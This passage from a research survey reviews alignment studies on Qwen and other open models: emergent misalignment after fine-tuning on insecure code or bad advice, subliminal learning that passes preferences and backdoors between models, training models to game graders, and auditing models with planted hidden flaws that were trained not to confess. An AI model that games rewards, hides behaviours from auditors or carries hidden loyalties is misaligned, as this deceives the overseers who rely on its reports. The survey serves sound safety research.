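Misalignment directions from two datasets were similar when both consisted of ordinary conversation, and much less similar when one consisted of code. An intervention on Olmo was consistent with this. After Olmo was trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

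Drake and Eberstadt found much the same in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the medical model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction or the insecure-code model's direction didn't help. A model's activity varies far more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After they corrected for this, the similarity between the financial-advice and sports-advice directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Some of the similarity in uncorrected comparisons may therefore have little to do with misalignment.

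The direction does affect behaviour, though. When Drake and Eberstadt took it from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining, 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, apparently because training compensated for the steering.

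Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were merely told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. These results weaken the popular interpretation that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character it learned from human writing. However, the harm scores came from a language model that agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.6).

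### Rates in other model families

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, offer the most even comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with the same LoRA settings and tested them with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and giving dangerous instructions. They excluded prompts on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measured the change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

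shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 points |
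| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 points |

The Qwen3 models' misalignment scores are in the middle, close to Gemma 3's and below Llama's. Emergent misalignment is therefore less specific to Qwen than the mathematics gains from training on random rewards. Matched training on harmless answers produced almost no shift, so the test prompts alone don't explain the results. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect a general loss of ability, because the model also lost 6.7 points on ordinary ability tests. Each model had only one training run per dataset.

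Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but it is too early to credit Alibaba's safety training. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary full attention, and the LoRA settings left the different mechanism in the other 48 untouched. Domingues and colleagues think the adapter may have had less influence on this model. Training all the weights could test this.

Insecure code is much less reliable than bad advice. In the same study, it produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although it did increase discrimination on the larger test. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models were significantly worse after insecure code with both seeds:

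- DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 3.06 and 4.42 points lower than its secure-code version.
- Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 and 1.21 points lower.

Llama-3.1-70B and the base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B showed the effect with only one seed. The other seven models, including both of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, never did. Bad medical advice made all 12 models more misaligned, though its subject matter overlaps with that of the test sentences, which also concern harm and safety.

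*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tests large models from OpenAI and Alibaba on the eight original questions. The table gives each model's average alignment score out of 100.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

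Secure code didn't harm the GPT models, but it lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points, about a third of the drop after insecure code. Without a secure-code control, researchers studying Qwen would attribute that third to emergent misalignment. The GPT and Qwen models may have responded differently because OpenAI's service trained the GPT models in full, while the Qwen models received LoRA adapters. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained on chemistry answers people had posted on a question-and-answer site, even the top-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most down-voted ones.

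### Why the rates differ

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's parameter count and how much alignment it lost from insecure code, but models with more than 200 billion parameters drive that correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear trend with size, which doesn't conflict with this result because their largest model had 70 billion parameters. For medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation was higher, at 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt saw no such trend within Qwen2.5, where the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models had similar rates of misalignment.

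Earlier safety training may also matter. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60, which remained after they controlled for model size). This may be partly because a model that starts near the top of a scale has further to fall. Starting scores also leave much unexplained, since GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B all began at about 93 in Costa and Vicente's results and ended more than 25 points apart.

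The amount of training has a clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, its programming version and Microsoft's Phi-4, and misalignment mostly rose as the error on the training examples fell. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. This never worked with medical advice. Two groups that use the same model and data but different numbers of training steps could therefore report very different rates of misalignment.

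Misalignment also depends on the format of the training data and the prompt. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on plain text without a chat template. The model gave misaligned answers to 4.8% of plain-text prompts and 2.1% of prompts in its usual chat template. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the question came as a programming template to fill in. An evaluation with ordinary chat questions may therefore miss some of the misalignment that code training causes.

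### What contamination does and doesn't threaten

Memorized answers to mathematics benchmarks such as MATH-500 matter little here, because the eight questions ask for opinions and advice and have no answer key. Domingues and colleagues, however, took their prompts from established benchmarks and acknowledge that these may have been in the models' pretraining data. The original questions have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them and on discussions of the right and wrong ways to answer. Nobody knows whether this would raise or lower the measured rates of misalignment. Rewording the questions would be an easy test, and the Domingues benchmark has a field for such paraphrases.

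A low refusal rate before training can distort comparisons on harmful prompts. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 50% of the time after training, but one started at 10% and the other at 40%. Their shifts are 0.44 and 0.17, although they now behave equally badly. Earlier tests found large differences in how well two Qwen models of the same size resisted jailbreaks, so researchers should measure each checkpoint before training it. The eight original questions are less affected because they are harmless and seldom call for a refusal. Rao and colleagues found that a standard jailbreak test showed no strong sign of the misalignment their models displayed on ordinary questions.

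A more immediate problem with Qwen2.5-Coder is that its base version tends to answer general questions with code, which a judge can't score for harmful advice. Drake and Eberstadt avoided it for their main experiments for this reason. In one test of the instruct version after full fine-tuning on insecure code, only 26% of the answers were in prose, and none of the 38 coherent prose answers was misaligned. With so few answers, the true rate could still be almost 8%, well above the 4.7% from the original experiment. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the share of prose to about 90%, and misalignment stayed below 2%. This confirmed that the rate was low, which the first result alone could not establish.

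Qwen's pretraining data also affects what a comparison of its base and instruct models can show. Drake and Eberstadt detected the misalignment direction in the Qwen2.5-32B base model. The direction may not come from human writing, because Alibaba trained Qwen2.5's base models partly on text from earlier instruction-tuned models. Drake and Eberstadt therefore claim only that the direction exists before post-training. With an open-data model such as OLMo, researchers could search the pretraining text for its source.

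## Other alignment experiments on Qwen and the traits it brings to them

Emergent misalignment comes from training examples that a person can recognise as bad. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They demonstrated it on OpenAI's models and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and several groups have since studied it on the same Qwen model.

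### How a trait passes through numbers

The usual procedure, as Nief, Fu and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), has four steps:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to love cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
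3. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining replies, often about 10,000. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count the answers that mention cats.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 such sequences in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A Qwen2.5-7B student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter then named cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

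Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason why a shared starting model should matter, which Tang, Anand and Paulo summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount, d. This shifts the teacher's outputs by about J × d, where J is a matrix recording how much each output responds to each parameter. The student starts from the same parameters, so it has the same J. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by:

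student's change = step size × Jᵀ × J × d

The overlap between this change and d is the step size times the squared length of J × d, which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompts therefore tends to move the student in the teacher's direction, even on subjects the prompts don't cover. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

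This argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that only has a special prompt, because its parameters haven't changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They estimated this vector with the same kind of subtraction used to find the misalignment direction, here between the cat prompt and a neutral one. The student hardly acquired the trait when they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, but did acquire it when they added the vector to a teacher without the cat prompt.

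The vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. A copy of the model can imitate those numbers by learning the vector, so it also comes to favour cats. Another model would need a different internal change to produce the same numbers. Blank and colleagues tested this indirectly on Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B by adding each model's own vector for a trait and measuring how well the model then predicted text that either model had written under the same trait. The vectors reliably helped each model predict its own text but helped less reliably with the other's, and OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

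A shared starting model isn't strictly necessary, though. Tang and colleagues trained many students under different settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. Most of the models were versions of Pythia with only 160 million parameters.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
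| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was real but mostly very small. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from sampled numbers. In that setting, a preference also passed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

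The effect requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer, contrary to two early conclusions. Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of LoRA because transfer rose and then fell with LoRA rank and disappeared under full fine-tuning, but they had used one learning rate for all ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, and with 500,000 sequences it was strong even under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues thought the effect required an adaptive optimizer, which scales the update for each parameter separately, but Feng's and Tang's groups both got it without one.

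Subliminal learning matters more when a whole field uses one model family, because researchers often have one Qwen model write or filter training data for another. Suppose a group publishes 50,000 worked solutions written by a version of Qwen2.5-7B with an unnoticed bias. Qwen2.5-7B models trained on that data in later studies could inherit the bias, even if a filter had removed every visible trace of it. The studies' matching results would then look like independent confirmation. Models from other families would mostly not inherit the bias, so training one on the same data would help expose it.

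Checking only for the teacher's own trait can miss some of what a student has learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that students sometimes moved further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. Most of this evidence concerns simple preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on) also passed to students.

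### Learning to game a grader

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 models on harmless examples of an assistant gaming a grader. If a grader counts keywords, for instance, the assistant might stuff its answer with them instead of answering well. The models also learned to game unfamiliar tasks, and some became broadly misaligned.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same examples. A judge model's score for gaming the grader rose from 20.9 to 63.5 points, but misaligned answers to general questions rose only from 0.45% to between 0.8% and 1.4%. Training the same starting model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat raised that rate to 28.5%. The harmless examples therefore taught this Qwen model to game the grader but had little effect on its wider behaviour.

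EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows how much an experiment's results can depend on the starting model. The non-profit research group created roughly 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checks. It first tried reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. These models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

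EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering half of the exploits and tested them on the other half. When asked to cheat, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were about equally capable, each finding about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%.

That doesn't make Qwen3 generally resistant. In the Countdown experiments described earlier, Qwen3-8B exploited a single weak check in most of its answers after fine-tuning on a few bad examples. EleutherAI continued with gpt-oss, which makes sense for testing ways to detect cheating, because that requires a model that cheats. But findings about how cheating spreads will then come from a model chosen because it cheats readily.

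Reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks also has different side effects in different models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the model learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on a more varied set of programming tasks but showed almost no broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad examples did make both misaligned, so the training method seems to matter as well as the model.

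### Models with planted flaws

Researchers who develop auditing methods need models with flaws that they know about and the auditor doesn't. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

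An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at its flaw. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the flawed model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less, and on the models hardest to audit they made the agent slightly worse on average.

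Sheshadri and colleagues list relying on a single starting model as a limitation, but they also released versions built on Qwen3-14B. These take up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 140 for the Llama versions, so universities will probably use the Qwen versions more.

Researchers who use AuditBench models should first check that the planted behaviours show up reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models against an ordinary Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the ordinary model had to exceed 20 points. If an auditing method finds nothing in one of the six that failed, the planted behaviour may be too weak to find.

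Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the starting model's own quirks can also mislead an auditor. Qwen3 often repeats the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects, so an agent looking for a secret political loyalty could report that quirk as the planted flaw. It would be less likely to make this mistake with Llama.

### Interpretability tools

Many studies of a model's internals use sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that translate the model's activity at one layer into a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can often work out what a feature stands for. They train the autoencoders separately for each model and layer, which is expensive, so academics depend on published sets. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five:

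| Release | Models | Activity covered | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention and feed-forward parts | Public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | The same three | Proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | The same three | Proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream only | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 instruct models | The same three as Llama Scope | Public |

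The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Qwen-Scope can therefore show what information is present after a layer, but not directly whether the attention or the feed-forward part added it.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) hoped *Gemma Scope* would make ambitious safety and interpretability research easier for others, whereas Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) mainly presents its autoencoders as tools for developing models, though it also aims to support research on how models work. In one example, a reply to an English prompt drifted into Chinese. Alibaba's team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the reply in English.

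Qwen-Scope's sparse autoencoders cover every layer of seven models with between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters. But six of these are base models, while most alignment experiments use instruct models. The Qwen team also filtered out extremely large activations before training the autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the exact cut-off is missing, so outsiders have to choose their own when they check how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct Qwen's activations.

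It isn't clear that better autoencoders would improve auditing much. Autoencoders gave Sheshadri's agent little benefit overall, though they raised its success from one run in 16 to eight in 16 on one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation.

### Censorship as a test case

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used a flaw that Chinese developers had already trained into their models, because a flaw planted by researchers may be easier to examine than one acquired in ordinary training. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Qwen3 often refuses or states falsehoods. But it sometimes answers correctly, so it must know at least some of the facts.

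The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for testing. For the test questions, they collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and checked them with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They then counted how many of these facts a model revealed over ten attempts at each question.

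Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it revealed 73%. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the missing facts, so this is good evidence that it already had them. Dropping the chat template and letting the model continue a text also worked well, as did putting 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs before the question. Neither method requires training.

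Censored models were also good at spotting their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's truthfulness almost as accurately as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini did.

The researchers chose questions that Qwen3 answers badly, so the 26% doesn't measure its general honesty. The score also penalizes omissions, so a short but truthful answer does poorly. Qwen's censorship still makes it a better test case than Llama or OLMo for drawing out withheld knowledge.

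Qwen's censorship can also confound other alignment experiments. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, made its answers more truthful, perhaps by weakening the censorship. A group that fine-tunes Qwen with a new honesty method and tests it on political questions could mistake this effect for a benefit of the method. Comparing the result with a second Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary chat would help separate the two.

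Qwen models can differ in how much they censor, and a model derived from a censored one may not inherit the censorship. Casademunt and colleagues considered DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B but left it out because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. They did not test Kimi or GLM.

### The model's name and its assistant habits

Qwen2.5's chat template inserts a default system prompt saying that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. This prompt can change the outcome of an experiment. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen students were trained under it on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers with the prompt present at test time, but in only 12.9% with it removed, close to the 8.9% baseline.

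Most of the learned preference depended on the word "Qwen" in the prompt. In the cat and eagle experiments, switching on the LoRA adapter only at that word reproduced most of the effect, and switching it on everywhere except that word produced very little. When the researchers trained and tested the wolf students under a prompt naming ChatGPT instead, up to 97.9% of answers mentioned wolves.

Researchers who change the system prompt between training and testing, or whose software inserts the default without their noticing, can therefore get opposite results from the same weights. Qwen's name can also interfere with scoring. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

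Users have also reported Qwen and other Chinese models introducing themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Such answers are weak evidence that a developer trained on another company's output, because the web is full of chatbot transcripts that could have been in the model's pretraining data. They would matter most in a study of how models recognise themselves or judge their own writing, and hardly at all in a mathematics experiment.

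The assistant-like habits of Qwen's base models, described earlier, are more likely to cause problems. A study of how post-training creates an assistant's character would start with part of that character already in place. The base model may also refuse some harmful requests, which would make safety training look more effective than it was unless the researchers counted refusals before training.

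The same habits help researchers fine-tune a Qwen base model, because it needs few examples to start answering questions. They also make Qwen useful for studying how assistant-written text affects a model, since researchers can compare it with Pythia, whose pretraining ended before chatbots became common.

### Do results on small models carry over?

A model with 7 billion parameters is far less capable than the systems that leading companies sell, and it has had different post-training. It may lack abilities that make a large model dangerous, such as planning over many steps, and a safety method that works on it may fail on a stronger model. But small open models allow experiments that companies don't permit on their best systems, such as editing activations or repeating a training run with many random seeds. Studies that ran the same experiment on both kinds of model are the useful ones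 to compare when judging whether results carry over.

Nief and colleagues report that Cloud's group found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models but much less consistently in open-weight ones. The experiments on Qwen understated the effect. The reason is hard to establish because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and Feng's results show that training settings alone can determine whether transfer occurs.

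Explanations can differ between models too. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the teacher's own. Students based on Pythia-160M kept 40% to 92% of the transferred preference, while students based on 1-billion-parameter OLMo models kept 5% to 36%. In similar tests by earlier groups, shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Here Qwen2.5-7B matched OpenAI's model better than the much smaller Pythia did, although GPT-4.1 nano is itself far from a frontier system.

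Emergent misalignment also appears in both kinds of model, but in the comparison described earlier, the secure-code control harmed Qwen3-235B and not GPT-4.1.

The methods for uncovering censored knowledge transferred best to other models. Casademunt and colleagues developed them on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, then tried the two that needed no training on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three models initially had honesty scores below 30%, and both methods raised them substantially. This is good evidence that the methods work on larger models with the same kind of censorship, but weaker evidence that they work on models that hide something for another reason, since few-shot examples seem to work partly by filling the context until the trained censorship weakens.
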